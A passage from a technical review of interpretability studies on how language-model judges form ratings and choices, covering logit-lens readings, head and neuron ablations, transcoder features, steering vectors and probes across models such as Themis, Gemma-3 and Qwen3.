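The rating each model gives depends on the type of error in the text. Themis gives 2 for swapped names and reversed meanings, 4 for wrong tenses and 3 for the rest. Prometheus gives 1 for swapped names and reversed meanings, and 4 for most other errors. The probability of the chosen digit ends up close to 1 in Themis. In Prometheus, the leading digit's probability peaks at about 0.5 near layer 30 and then falls, which fits the negative effect of the last MLP layer.

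The steep rise at layer 26 shows when the model starts to favour digits over all other tokens, so "decision" is too strong a word for it. The model could have reached its judgement ten layers earlier and held it in a form the unembedding doesn't translate into digits, and the curve would look the same. The rise also occurs at the same depth for every kind of error. This suggests a switch to producing a number, since some errors should take longer to evaluate than others.

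Evidence from other graders supports this reading. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) reports tests on 41 models in which researchers copied the residual stream from one run into another, one layer at a time. The copied vector first changed the verdict at a median of 58 per cent of the network's depth, or around layer 18 or 19 in a 32-layer model. This was before the verdict could be read off. Themis also shows large MLP effects at layers 17 and 18, well before any digit becomes likely.

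The lens also has a technical weakness, because middle layers may not represent information in the same way as the last layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the plain version gave no plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and proposed a version that learns a separate correction for each layer. Vasava and Jiang kept the plain version to compare models from different families, and they treat the probabilities before layer 26 as only a rough guide. A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, first multiplies a layer's vector by the average effect that changes at that layer have on the last layer. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) uses it to account for the remaining layers when estimating what a model is about to output.

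### Removing attention heads one at a time

Vasava and Jiang also zeroed each of the 1,024 heads in each grader while it rated the altered summaries. Removing some heads moved the rating towards its clean value, so these heads had been helping to lower it. Removing others lowered the rating further. Both types occur in layers 10 and 11 of Themis for every kind of error.

These two layers contain 30.2 per cent of the heads whose removal had an effect above a set threshold, compared with the 6.25 per cent expected if those heads were spread evenly over all 32 layers. Vasava and Jiang conclude that a small, dedicated group of heads implements the verdict, but about 70 per cent of the heads above the threshold are in other layers. In Prometheus, layers 10 to 15 contain 39.9 per cent, roughly twice what an even spread would give. Removing any single head above layer 15 had little effect in either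 grader.

That last result is part of the case for attributing the upper layers' work to the MLPs, but Vasava and Jiang removed only heads, one at a time, and never an MLP layer. Their patches show that restoring an upper MLP layer helps recover the clean rating, but it is still unknown whether the grader could rate a summary without that layer. Several heads above layer 15 might also matter as a group, if the others can compensate when one is removed.

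### The same layers before training as a grader

Llama-3-8B already has the main stages, in which attention brings in information about the error around layer 13 and the upper MLP layers change the rating. For the seven kinds of error that Vasava and Jiang could measure in both models, the upper-layer effect averages 0.131 in Llama-3-8B and 0.149 in Themis, which is about 14 per cent higher. They say that the size of the effect matches, but the figure they give for Themis, 0.125, is for swapped names alone.

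The increase varies by type of error. Themis has about 0.18 on wrong prepositions and tenses, against 0.14 for Llama-3-8B, but the two models are nearly equal on swapped names and reversed meanings. Training may therefore have made the upper layers respond more strongly to some faults. The comparison is loose, though, because the filter selects different pairs for each model, and only about 39 per cent of pairs changed Llama-3-8B's rating.

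The larger difference is below layer 15. Vasava and Jiang conclude that training as a grader suppresses the early MLP contribution, but the drop could also mean that some information about the error reaches the last position earlier in Llama-3-8B, where the lower MLP layers could then process it. They ran no such comparison for Prometheus and Mistral-7B.

### Features inside the MLP layers of Gemma-3-12B

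Patching an MLP layer shows that its output matters but not what the output contains. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A transcoder is a substitute for one MLP layer that researchers train to be easier to read. It receives the same input x as the layer and learns to reproduce its output as a sum:

MLP(x) ≈ f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + … + fₙ(x) dₙ

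Each d is a fixed vector, and each f is the strength of one feature. The sum has the same form as the sum over neurons, except that training pushes nearly all the feature strengths to zero on any given input. Researchers can then check what kinds of text activate the few features that remain.

Feldhus and colleagues used public transcoders with about 16,000 features per layer to study Gemma-3-12B, which has 48 layers. They covered only two tasks, rating the grammar of a sentence (CoLA) and rating the similarity of two sentences (STS-B), and looked only at the layers and positions where they had found an important MLP by circuit tracing. At each of these places, they picked features that were active on all or most prompts, then inspected by hand where those features fired in a sample of 100 million tokens of ordinary text.

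On the grammar task, most of the top features from layer 25 to layer 40 signal that a number comes next, whatever the rating will be. One feature in layer 25 fires on the first digit of numbers in many kinds of text, such as "15%" or "1849", and also just before the end of every rating prompt. A smaller group of features depends on the prompt. Two of these, in layers 25 and 26, tend to appear when the rating is low, but in ordinary text they also respond to dates, counts and list items. The last layer, 47, has a feature that fires on the numbers 1 to 3 in ordinary text and ranks among the top features for ungrammatical sentences but not for grammatical ones.

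In the similarity task, the model goes through more stages before reaching the same state. In layers 15 to 21, active features are scattered across the whole prompt, and Feldhus and colleagues could not interpret most of them. In layers 22 to 24, activity is concentrated at the question mark that ends the instruction. The number features dominate from layer 25.

### Whether these MLP layers compute quality

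According to Feldhus and colleagues, the components shared by a model's rating and classification circuits process the core judgement. The features give little direct support for this, at least in the late MLP layers, where most of the interpretable ones concern the form of the answer. The features that do follow the rating may represent a low number rather than a poor text. Reversing the scale, so that 1 is the best score, would distinguish the two. A feature for poor quality should still fire on ungrammatical sentences, while a feature for low numbers should fire on grammatical ones instead.

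But the tracing counts only differences between a good text and a bad one, so the number features can't explain why it picked out these layers. Suppose a layer writes 5 units of "a number comes next" for both texts, and 1.0 unit of "low rating" for the bad text but 0.2 for the good one. The number signal cancels, and only the 0.8-unit difference in "low rating" counts towards the score. So part of what these layers write does vary with the text, even if that part is small.

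The search may also have missed features that track quality, because these should be strong on some prompts and weak on others, and Feldhus and colleagues looked mainly for features that were active on nearly all prompts. Ranking features by how much they differ between the two texts of a pair would have been a better way to find them. Larger transcoders, with 262,000 features per layer, might split the mixed features into clearer ones, but they needed too much memory. Nobody switched off any of the features the search found to see whether the rating changed.

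The logit lens provides some evidence that the model evaluates a text before it produces digits. Feldhus and colleagues applied it to the difference between high-rating and low-rating activations at the shared components, rather than to the whole residual stream. Between about 50 and 85 per cent of the network's depth, the top-ranked words included "confirm", "verify" and "identical", and digits appeared only at the end. These words suggest agreement or a match, which is close to what a similarity rating measures. But the shared components include attention heads, so the result doesn't show that the MLP layers produce the signal. Feldhus and colleagues treat it as a correlation, not as proof that the model uses these directions.

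The number features also give a reason to distrust zero ablation here, because zeroing one of these layers could stop the model from printing a rating without changing how it evaluates the text.

### Late MLP layers and moral verdicts

Late MLP layers can also shift a one-word answer. Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, studied how Llama-3-8B-Instruct completes sentences such as "Lying to save lives is morally…". They paired each sentence with a close variant that implies the opposite verdict, such as "Lying to save face is morally…", and built 284 pairs by rewording a smaller set. They measured the logit of permissive words such as "acceptable" minus the logit of restrictive words such as "wrong".

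In this steering experiment, Liga and Yu took the difference between the two prompts' MLP outputs at the last token and added a small multiple of it while the model processed one of the prompts. To set a threshold for success, they first applied the same treatment to neutral sentences about things like the weather. They chose 0.078 because 95 per cent of the shifts on those sentences were no larger than that.

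Steering ten MLP layers at once, ranging from layer 0 to layer 31, passed the threshold in the expected direction on 20.1 per cent of pairs at the highest strength tested and on 3.5 per cent at the next strength down.

They then changed only a few "neurons" in layers 28 and 31, choosing those that differed most between the two prompts. In their formulas, a neuron is one entry of the layer's output vector, not one of the hidden units described earlier. Changing one neuron per layer "flipped" 89.1 per cent of pairs, and changing five or ten per layer flipped all of them. Reversing the sign of the change reversed nearly all the flips with one neuron per layer, and all of them with five or ten.

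The figure of 100 per cent is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because a flip means only that the difference in logits moved by more than 0.039, half the earlier threshold. For a choice between two words, that is a move in probability from 50 to 51 per cent. A flip can't mean that the answer changed from "wrong" to "acceptable", since the model already preferred the permissive words on 253 of the 284 prompts before any steering.

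The direction of the effect is also almost guaranteed. For each neuron, Liga and Yu first tried a small change to see which sign made the permissive words more likely, then used that sign. Layer 31 feeds almost directly into the unembedding, so changing nearly any entry of its output will make some words more likely relative to others. If a small change has a roughly linear effect, reversing the change will reverse the effect.

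The experiment needs a comparison with randomly chosen neurons. Liga and Yu list random directions and zeroing as next steps. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* uses this kind of control on 14 models. It replaces the values of selected neurons with their averages, subtracts the mean effect of ten random lists of similarly active neurons, and tests each list on sentence pairs not used to select it. It also runs the test on descriptive sentences, since a neuron that matters equally for those is not specific to moral judgement.

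Liga and Yu checked for side effects and found that the model's text on neutral prompts stayed the same in all 852 comparisons. But a shift of a few hundredths in the logits rarely changes which word is most likely. This test was less sensitive than the one they used for the moral prompts, so the contrast between the results can't show that the neurons are specific to moral questions.

### Roles that recur

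| Possible role of the MLP layers | Vasava and Jiang | Feldhus and colleagues | Liga and Yu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing the altered word early on | Patching effects in layers 0–5 | Early MLP layers in the circuits | Not tested |
| Preparing to output a number | Digits become likely after about layer 22 | Number features from layer 25 | Answers are words |
| Favouring one answer over another | Upper layers at the last position, with a reversed last layer in Prometheus | A few features, clearest in layer 47 | Small shifts from layers 28 and 31 |
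| Evaluating the text | Attributed mainly to attention | Middle-layer features hard to interpret | Not tested |

Only the third role has some support in all three studies, and the strength of the support varies. Vasava and Jiang restored values that the grader itself produces, Feldhus and colleagues observed features without intervening on them, and Liga and Yu added artificial values.

Evidence that MLP layers evaluate text is weakest for the middle of the network, where the model would have to judge the text good or bad before any digit appears. Vasava and Jiang attribute the comparison to attention, but an attention head mostly outputs a weighted mixture of its inputs, and an MLP layer could still turn that mixture into a judgement. The best place to look for that step is layers 17 and 18, where they found strong MLP effects just after the information arrives and several layers before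 any digit becomes likely.

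## How an internal judgement becomes a rating or a label

Gemma-3-12B rated the sentence pair about the boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether the sentences were similar. The model may have evaluated the sentences differently under the two prompts, or it may have made one evaluation and turned it into an answer in two different ways. Feldhus and colleagues argue for the second explanation. In their account, the components shared by a model's rating and classification circuits, which they call the Latent Evaluator, compute a stable judgement. The unshared components, or Task Formatters, then turn that judgement into a digit or a word, and they attribute the inconsistency to this step.

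The two answers alone can't settle this. A rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, so a model that says "Yes" only to very similar sentences could give both answers from one judgement without error. Testing the explanation requires changing the model's internal state under one format and measuring the effect under another.

### Steering along an average difference

To build a steering vector, Feldhus and colleagues run both prompts of each minimal pair and subtract the corrupted activation from the clean one at every component of the Latent Evaluator. As in their circuit tracing, they correct the sign so that the difference always points from the low rating to the high one. Averaging over all pairs gives one vector v for each component. They then add a multiple of v while the model rates texts from a different dataset:

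new activation = old activation + α·v

The table shows the average expected rating before and after steering with α = 2. In the middle column, the vector comes from grammar ratings and the model rates whether one sentence follows from another. In the right-hand column, the vector comes from yes-or-no questions about similarity and the model rates similarity from 1 to 5.

| | Grammar to entailment | Yes/no to rating |
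|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.75 → 4.94 | 2.86 → 2.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.32 → 4.98 | 3.04 → 3.47 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3.27 → 4.21 | 3.40 → 2.74 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.87 → 4.96 | 2.94 → 3.01 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.36 → 4.94 | 3.71 → 3.70 |

Feldhus and colleagues take the transfer from grammar to entailment as evidence of a shared judgement direction. But both tasks use a scale of 1 to 5, so the vector also contains the difference between preparing to output a high digit and a low one. Adding that difference would raise the rating on any task with the same scale. In Qwen2.5-7B, nearly every text got about a 5, whether or not the second sentence followed from the first, and the standard deviation of the ratings fell from 1.53 to 0.05. Either a strong push towards "good" or a strong push towards "5" would produce this result.

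The transfer from yes/no to rating failed in all five models, apart from a modest rise in Llama-3.1-8B. Feldhus and colleagues call the shifts negligible, which is true only of the two largest models. The rating fell by 0.78 in Qwen2.5-7B and by 0.66 in Gemma-3-12B. They argue that the failure supports their account because a categorical answer needs a different formatter from a rating. However, the vector came from the shared components and went back into them. If those components represent good and bad in the same way under both formats, the yes/no vector should have raised ratings much as the grammar vector did.

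The random controls show that the vector's direction matters. On 100 pairs per test in Gemma-3-12B, a vector from the entailment task raised similarity ratings from 3.44 to 4.61, while ten sets of random vectors of the same length lowered them to between 1.80 and 2.21. The vector from the grammar task raised entailment ratings only from 3.48 to 3.82, about a third of the rise in the table, and random vectors again lowered them. These controls rule out the vector's length as the cause of the higher ratings, but they can't show whether the vector represents the judgement "good" or the answer "5".

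### Training a rotation to find one direction

Boundless DAS (DAS stands for distributed alignment search) finds a direction by training. Feldhus and colleagues apply it to a single attention head in layer 45 of Gemma-3-12B's 48 layers:

1. Run the clean and the corrupted prompt and save the head's output at the last position.
2. Multiply both outputs by a rotation matrix, which describes the same vectors along new axes.
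3. Replace the first coordinate of the corrupted output with the clean one.
4. Rotate back and let the model finish.
5. Adjust the rotation until the model prints the rating that it gave to the clean prompt.

Suppose the head's output is (1, 2) in the corrupted run and (3, 3) in the clean run, and the first new axis points along (0.6, 0.8). The coordinates along this axis are 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 in the corrupted run and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.2 in the clean run. Replacing 2.2 with 4.2 adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) to the corrupted output, which becomes (2.2, 3.6). The component at right angles to the axis stays the same.

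The training uses 100 pairs and the model's own ratings, without human labels. In the pair about the boy and the lake, changing this one coordinate moved the rating from 3 to 4, and the rating switched when the change was between half and full strength.

At twice the normal strength, the trained direction lowered the average rating by 0.42 on entailment and 0.49 on similarity, while ten random rotations changed it by less than 0.01. Feldhus and colleagues conclude that the trained direction is specific to judgement. This comparison is weaker than the one for steering because a random axis in a high-dimensional space captures only a tiny part of the difference between two runs, so replacing the coordinate along it changes little. The trained direction also lowered the average, whereas the steering vectors raised it. The average can't show whether individual ratings moved towards their clean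 values, because half of the clean prompts deserve the lower rating.

### Moving a judgement from a rating to a label

Format Transfer Injection tests the proposed explanation more directly. Feldhus and colleagues save the Latent Evaluator's outputs from runs in which the model gives a text an expected rating above 4. They then insert them into a run on a classification prompt that would normally produce a negative answer. If the outputs carry a judgement that doesn't depend on the format, the answer should flip to "Yes" or "Entailment". The table gives the percentage of answers that flipped, rounded to whole numbers. An asterisk marks results from 26 or fewer pairs.

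| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 100* | 92* | 25* | 15 | 0 |
| Entailment | 99 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Similarity | 100 | 5 | – | 50 | 97 |
| Yelp reviews | 66 | 31 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| RewardBench | 100 | 41 | 22* | 8* | 5* |

For Qwen2.5-7B, at least 99 per cent of answers flipped on three tasks with 84 to 324 pairs each, and the average probability of the positive answer on RewardBench rose from 1.6 to 96.9 per cent. The model never printed "5", so the injected outputs can't have carried only an instruction to print that digit. But fewer than 10 per cent of answers flipped in 11 of the 24 combinations.

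Even the successful flips don't prove that the injection transferred a finished judgement. The Latent Evaluator can include early MLP layers that encode the input, so the injection may carry information about the good text into the classification run, where later layers evaluate it. A useful control would be to inject outputs from a low-rated run, which should leave the answer at "No".

How much of the network the injection overwrites may also matter. In the version that Feldhus and colleagues use for ablation, the Latent Evaluator has nine MLP layers and one head in Qwen2.5-7B, but two MLP layers in Qwen2.5-14B and three in Gemma-3-27B. If the injected sets differ in the same way, the smaller Qwen model would receive a much larger intervention. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Latent Evaluator in Llama-3.1-8B has eight MLP layers and few of that model's answers flipped.

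### A selective formatter or a format-specific pattern

Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the Task Formatter, which they say uses the injected judgement in some cases but not in others. They concede that an injection could also fail because the Latent Evaluator's own pattern depends on the format, so the classification run receives a pattern it can't use.

Their argument for a selective formatter relies partly on the number of possible labels. The entailment task has three labels, and a logit-lens reading of Gemma-3-27B's late layers shows probability spread over all of them, with the largest share only 2.7 times the smallest. For the similarity task, the ratio is about 19. They suggest that the injected signal is split among the three entailment labels, so none dominates.

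If so, "Entailment" should at least become more likely. In Gemma-3-27B its average probability was 8.0 per cent both before and after the injection, and in Qwen2.5-14B it rose only from 4.2 to 4.9 per cent. The number of labels also doesn't predict several other results. Qwen2.5-7B flipped almost every entailment answer even though that task has three labels, and Gemma-3-27B flipped none of its grammar answers even though that task has only two, yes and no.

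They also say that the formatter becomes more selective in larger models, since fewer answers flip on RewardBench and Yelp as models grow. The flip rates do fall with size in the two Qwen models. In the Gemma models, the Yelp flip rate rose from 0.0 to 1.1 per cent, and each RewardBench rate comes from 26 or fewer pairs.

The reverse test injects activations from a confident "Yes" into a rating prompt where the model's preferred digit is below 4. Feldhus and colleagues predicted that the signal would spread over the five digits without making 4 or 5 the preferred digit. In 22 of 24 combinations, the preferred digit stayed below 4 in at least 93 per cent of pairs. The exceptions were Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench, where it rose to 4 or 5 in 58 per cent of pairs, and Gemma-3-12B on similarity, where it did so in 38 per cent.

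But if the signal had spread over five digits, the low expected ratings should have moved noticeably towards 3. Only 8 of the 24 averages rose by more than 0.1 points. Gemma-3-27B's averages moved by at most 0.02, and Qwen2.5-7B's average grammar rating fell from 2.29 to 1.65. In most cases the injected pattern seems to have been either not used in the rating run or decoded incorrectly. This fits the rival explanation at least as well.

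Feldhus and colleagues argue against the rival explanation by citing the successful steering between tasks and the similar words that the logit lens finds under both formats. The steering succeeded only between rating tasks, so it can't show that the pattern is the same under classification. The logit lens was applied to both formats, but it doesn't test whether the model uses the information it finds. The evidence therefore supports the view that a judgement can transfer between formats in Qwen2.5-7B, but leaves open what causes most failures in the other models.

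### Separating a judgement from its expression

A judgement could still be stable in the middle of the network and become tied to a format later. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, using yes-or-no judgements of whether an answer is correct, whether one statement follows from another, and whether a response is safe. They kept the text fixed and changed only the instruction, for example by asking whether an answer was incorrect instead of correct, or by telling the model to say "No" for a correct answer.

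Their readout is a simple linear probe. They average the activations for correct answers and for incorrect answers, and use the difference between the two averages as a direction w. They measure it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. They fit w under the ordinary yes-or-no instruction and then apply it unchanged. Switching to letters or full sentences barely affects it, but changing what the answer means does, and only in late layers:

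| Depth in the network | "Yes" means correct | "No" means correct | "Is it incorrect?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.786 | 0.781 | 0.783 |
| Nine tenths | 0.813 | 0.648 | 0.632 |

To remove this interference, Jang and colleagues subtract the activations for the same text under two instructions. The text is the same, so the difference reflects the instruction. They collect the main directions of these differences, typically about eight, as the columns of a matrix E, and remove from w everything that lies along them:

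w_isolated = w − E Eᵀ w

The isolated readout is w with its components along the directions in E removed. For example, if w is (2, 1, 3) and E contains only the third axis, the isolated readout is (2, 1, 0). In the last layer, this correction raised the AUROC for the question "Is it incorrect?" from 0.650 to 0.802, close to the 0.805 of a readout fitted directly to that question, even though E came from other instructions and tasks. Removing random directions did not restore the readout.

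They also steered along the readout at a middle layer. One unit of steering raised the logit of the answer meaning "correct", relative to the other answer, by 2.39 when the answers were yes and no, by 1.30 when "A" meant correct, and by 0.46 when "B" did. Steering therefore does more than favour one letter, although the weaker effect for "B" suggests that the letter also matters. Random directions had essentially no effect.

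These results support the view that judgement and expression are separate, but they also suggest why the Latent Evaluator's pattern may depend on the rating format. The three attention heads that Feldhus and colleagues highlight in Gemma-3-12B's Latent Evaluator are in the model's last three layers, and Jang and colleagues find judgement and expression mixed at that depth. Outputs copied from those heads could easily carry the rating format as well as the judgement.

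Jang and colleagues did not test ratings from 1 to 5, and they say their separation is not a breakdown of the model's mechanism. A readout at the end of the candidate answer, before any question about correctness, already reaches 0.741. Agreement between instructions in the middle layers may therefore partly reflect information that was present before the model had to judge anything.

Ratings may also form later in the network than other verdicts. *Opening LLM Judges* finds that when a model chooses between two answers, copying the residual stream first changes the verdict at a median depth of 58 per cent, whereas the rating of a single answer forms at 90 to 100 per cent of the network's depth. It is therefore less certain that a stable judgement exists halfway through the network for ratings.

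### Internal readouts and human labels

If the model's answer distorts a better internal judgement, a direct reading of that judgement should match human labels more closely than the answer does. Feldhus and colleagues compared four signals with human labels by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two lists put the items in the same order. The supervised probe learns from human labels, unlike the direction from Boundless DAS. The table averages their results over the five models.

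| | Similarity | Yelp reviews | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely digit | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Expected rating | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Supervised probe | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| Learned direction | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.39 |

Feldhus and colleagues recommend the learned direction mainly for small preference datasets, because on RewardBench it beats the most likely digit in four of five models, by 0.003 to 0.022. The expected rating, which needs no access to the model's activations, beats the learned direction in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and both exceptions are in Llama-3.1-8B. The expected rating is therefore the better first option for someone who wants better scores from these models. The learned direction's close agreement with the model's own ratings is unsurprising, since it was trained to reproduce them.

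The supervised probe follows a method that Girrbach, Su and colleagues describe in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025). They prompt a model to judge a response, save its activations, and train a small classifier on them to separate good responses from bad ones, without changing the model itself. Preference datasets can supply the training labels, with the preferred response counted as good and the rejected one as bad.

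Probes help most when superficial features mislead a judge. On LLMBar, a benchmark where the worse of two answers looks better, *Opening LLM Judges* finds that the verdicts of 50 judges agree with people 46 per cent of the time, while a probe on their activations reaches 85 per cent. Much of this gain may come from length, since always choosing the shorter answer reaches about 80 per cent. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe still reached 69 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for probes trained on shuffled labels.

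Across eight benchmarks, the probe's advantage closely followed how well length alone predicted the human label. Probes gave no consistent improvement on two other tasks, where judges scored one answer at a time. This matches the small differences in Feldhus and colleagues' comparison, where the models also rated one item at a time.

High probe accuracies can also come from errors in the evaluation. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) withdrew two results from an earlier version. Both used Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a model that runs its layers four times for each token, and HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose between two replies. A small network trained on the model's activations had appeared to identify the preferred reply 95.2 per cent of the time, and a linear probe 84.5 per cent.

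The network had learned to favour whichever reply came first, and the test always put the preferred reply first. A rerun of that test gave 94.9 per cent accuracy, which fell to 19.2 per cent when the replies were swapped. Scoring both orders gives 64.7 per cent. The linear probe was tested on the same differences between replies that it had trained on, with their signs reversed. Its accuracy drops to 61.5 per cent when no pair appears in both the training and the test data.

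An intermediate correction lowered the linear probe's accuracy too far, to 56.5 per cent, because the evaluation counted 649 of 8,000 test pairs with identical inputs as errors. The inputs were identical because Kirin had cut long conversations at 384 tokens, which removed the final replies, the only part that differed. The corrected accuracies still exceed the 52 per cent from choosing the longer reply, so the activations contain some information about human preference. On the same dataset, the probes in *Opening LLM Judges* reach 56 per cent, slightly below the 58 per cent that the judges' own verdicts reach after averaging over both orders.

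## Where models compute their own choices between options

When a model grades a text, researchers can usually compare the grade with a human label. Often no such label exists when a model picks between two investments or names a number between 1 and 30, so researchers define its preference as the way it divides probability among the possible answers. They then look for components that change this division. Preference in this sense is a pattern in the outputs and implies nothing about experiences or interests.

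Experiments on choices use the same interventions as experiments on ratings but need different controls. If intervening on a component changes the model's choice, that component may help compare the options, or it may only help the model print "2" instead of "3".

### Pain, pleasure and points

In Bianco and Shiller's points game, Gemma-2-9B-it's choice depended heavily on whether the prompt stated the intensity as a number or in words. The table gives the percentage of valid answers in which the model chose 2, which leaves it a point worse off.

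| | Intensity from 1 to 10 | Intensity in words |
|---|---|---|
| Pain for choosing 3 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Pleasure for choosing 2 | 97.8 | 0.25 |

The model gave up a point for pleasure when the prompt stated its intensity as a number, but almost never when the prompt called it "intense" or "exhilarating". The level of pain made no visible difference. In 498 valid answers to the numerical version, the model never chose 3, even at level 1. Linear probes could estimate the stated intensity from the activations, more accurately from the outputs of attention and MLP layers than from the residual stream. But because the model's choice was the same at every level of pain, this information explains little about that choice.

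Bianco and Shiller computed a pain-to-pleasure direction by subtracting the average activation for pain prompts from the average for pleasure prompts. Before any change, the logit for "2" was 1.25 higher than the logit for "3", which would give 2 a probability of 78 per cent if these were the only two answers. Adding the direction to the attention output of layer 14 at the highest strength raised the difference to 3.25, and subtracting it lowered the difference to −0.94, which favours 3. Doing the same to the residual stream after layer 15 gave differences of 2.19 and −0.31.

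These shifts required adding a vector of length one multiplied by 200, while multiplying it by one or two had almost no effect. After layer 13, a push towards pleasure instead made 2 less likely relative to 3. Bianco and Shiller confirmed that their tools worked by also pushing along the direction that separates the two digits in the unembedding matrix, which moved the difference by 50 to 59. However, they did not try random vectors of the same length, so part of the effect may come from the size of the push.

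Removing information had much smaller effects. Deleting the pain-to-pleasure direction from the residual stream after layer 15 reduced the logit difference only from 1.25 to 1.125. Deleting it from the attention output of layer 14 did not change the difference, and neither did replacing the whole residual stream vector after layer 15 with the average for pain or pleasure prompts.

Bianco and Shiller suggest that several heads carry the same information, so the model can do without any one of them. Alternatively, the choice may form in a later layer. Bianco and Shiller intervened only at the last position, and 26 layers follow layer 15. Attention heads in those layers can still read the sentence about pain or pleasure from earlier positions, so overwriting the last position at too early a layer would have no effect.

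The causal results therefore concern directions in the residual stream and in attention outputs. Bianco and Shiller trained probes on MLP outputs but report no intervention on them, so their study can't show whether MLP layers affect this choice.

### A single MLP neuron and the choice between 17 and 15

More direct evidence about MLP layers comes from a simpler choice. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) asked language models for a number within a range such as 1 to 30. Every integer in the range is a valid answer, but Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, gave 17 about 79 per cent of the probability it assigned to valid numbers.

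Huang and Liu searched the last quarter of the layers for a single neuron that influences the choice of number, and selected neuron 8172 in layer 29. Setting it to zero made 17 much more likely when the range was 1 to 40, and 17 remained the most likely answer when the range was 1 to 30. On 16 new wordings of the request with the range 1 to 40, zeroing the neuron raised the share of replies with 17 from 2 to 77 per cent. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing a different neuron in layer 29 raised the share from 15 to 95 per cent. No single neuron met their criterion in two other models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B.

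As a control, they zeroed 100 random neurons whose output vectors had the same length. None raised the probability of 17 by more than 0.3 percentage points. This control is somewhat weak, because zeroing a neuron that is nearly inactive on a prompt removes almost nothing, whatever the length of its output vector.

A later experiment added a fixed amount to neuron 8172's activation and compared this with a control edit to another neuron that added a vector of equal size to the residual stream. Across 18 prompts with the range 1 to 30, raising neuron 8172 shifted the log-odds of 17 against 15 towards 15 every time, by 0.284 on average. The control edit shifted them towards 17 by 0.074.

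Only one of the 199 conditions that Huang and Liu measured in this experiment changed the model's favourite number. The prompt was "Pick one integer in the inclusive interval [1, 30]", and the edit raised the neuron's value from −9.86 to −8.04:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 17 | 0.596 | 0.492 |
| Probability of 15 | 0.404 | 0.507 |
| Log-odds of 17 against 15 | 0.39 | −0.03 |
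| Log-odds of 17 against 23 | 15.03 | 15.43 |

Measured against 23 alone, the edit seems to strengthen the preference for 17, although it makes 17 less likely and 15 the winner.

The answer changed because the two numbers were almost equally likely on this prompt. On the median prompt, one was hundreds of millions of times as likely as the other. Huang and Liu also tried a slightly larger edit on a new wording, which lowered the log-odds of 7 over 5 as the second digit from 10.93 to 10.57. This shift of 0.36 is close to the 0.42 on the original prompt, but the model still answered 17. How often an edit changes the answer therefore depends at least as much on how close the options were as on what the neuron does.

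### From the neuron to the second digit

Both 17 and 15 begin with the digit 1, and Huang and Liu removed the edit before the model processed that digit. The edit still changed the next digit. Its effect must therefore have persisted in the keys and values that the layers above 29 stored for the earlier position, because the model keeps nothing else from that position.

Swapping the stored keys and values between the edited and unedited runs in layers 30 to 35 completely swapped the answers. Layers 32 and 33 alone accounted for about 68 per cent of the difference in log-odds, with about 54 per cent from the values and about 14 per cent from the keys. The edit therefore mostly changed what the attention heads copied and had less effect on which positions they attended to.

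In layer 33, attention head 26 had the largest measured effect. Huang and Liu replaced its output with what it would have been if the stored values in layers 32 and 33 had come from the unedited run. This moved the log-odds of 7 against 5 from −0.03 to 0.12 and restored the answer 17. Doing the same to the other 31 heads together moved the log-odds only to 0.004, but also restored 17. Restoring the answer is therefore a poor test of which heads matter most when the options are this close.

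The next experiment gives the clearest evidence in these studies that late MLP layers process a choice. Head 26 and the other 31 heads push almost equally hard towards 7 if one counts only what they write directly to the output, but their final effects differ greatly. Huang and Liu repeated the replacement while holding the outputs of MLP layers 34 and 35 at their previous values:

| Effect on the log-odds of 7 against 5 | Head 26 | Other 31 heads |
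|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| Final effect | 0.153 | 0.034 |
| Final effect with both MLP layers held fixed | 0.033 | 0.031 |

So about 78 per cent of head 26's final effect depended on how those two MLP layers responded to it. Only one of 12 new wordings met the conditions for the test, mostly because the model answered the others with a number other than 17. The result held on that prompt, where keeping the MLP layers fixed reduced the gap between the two effects from 0.147 to 0.010.

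These experiments trace a change that the researchers imposed, so they don't show what makes the model's choice vary from one prompt to another. Huang and Liu tested that separately with ordinary requests for a number and requests for a random number. They copied an activation from one kind of prompt (the donor) into the other and measured how far the answers moved towards the donor's:

progress = 1 − (distance to the donor after copying / distance before copying)

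The distance compares the two sets of probabilities over all valid numbers. If it falls from 0.5 to 0.3, progress is 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.4. As with the normalised effect, 1 means a full match and a negative score means movement in the wrong direction.

Copying the whole residual stream vector at layer 29 gave a score of 0.42 in Qwen3-4B and 0.35 in Qwen3-8B. Copying only the selected neuron gave −0.06 and −0.04. Setting the neuron by hand can shift the choice substantially, but on average the neuron carries almost none of the instruction's effect.

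### How the wording of the task moves the location

A choice between money now and money later has more structure than a choice between numbers, because the options differ in reward and delay. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, describe such a choice with the formula

value = λ(delay) × reward

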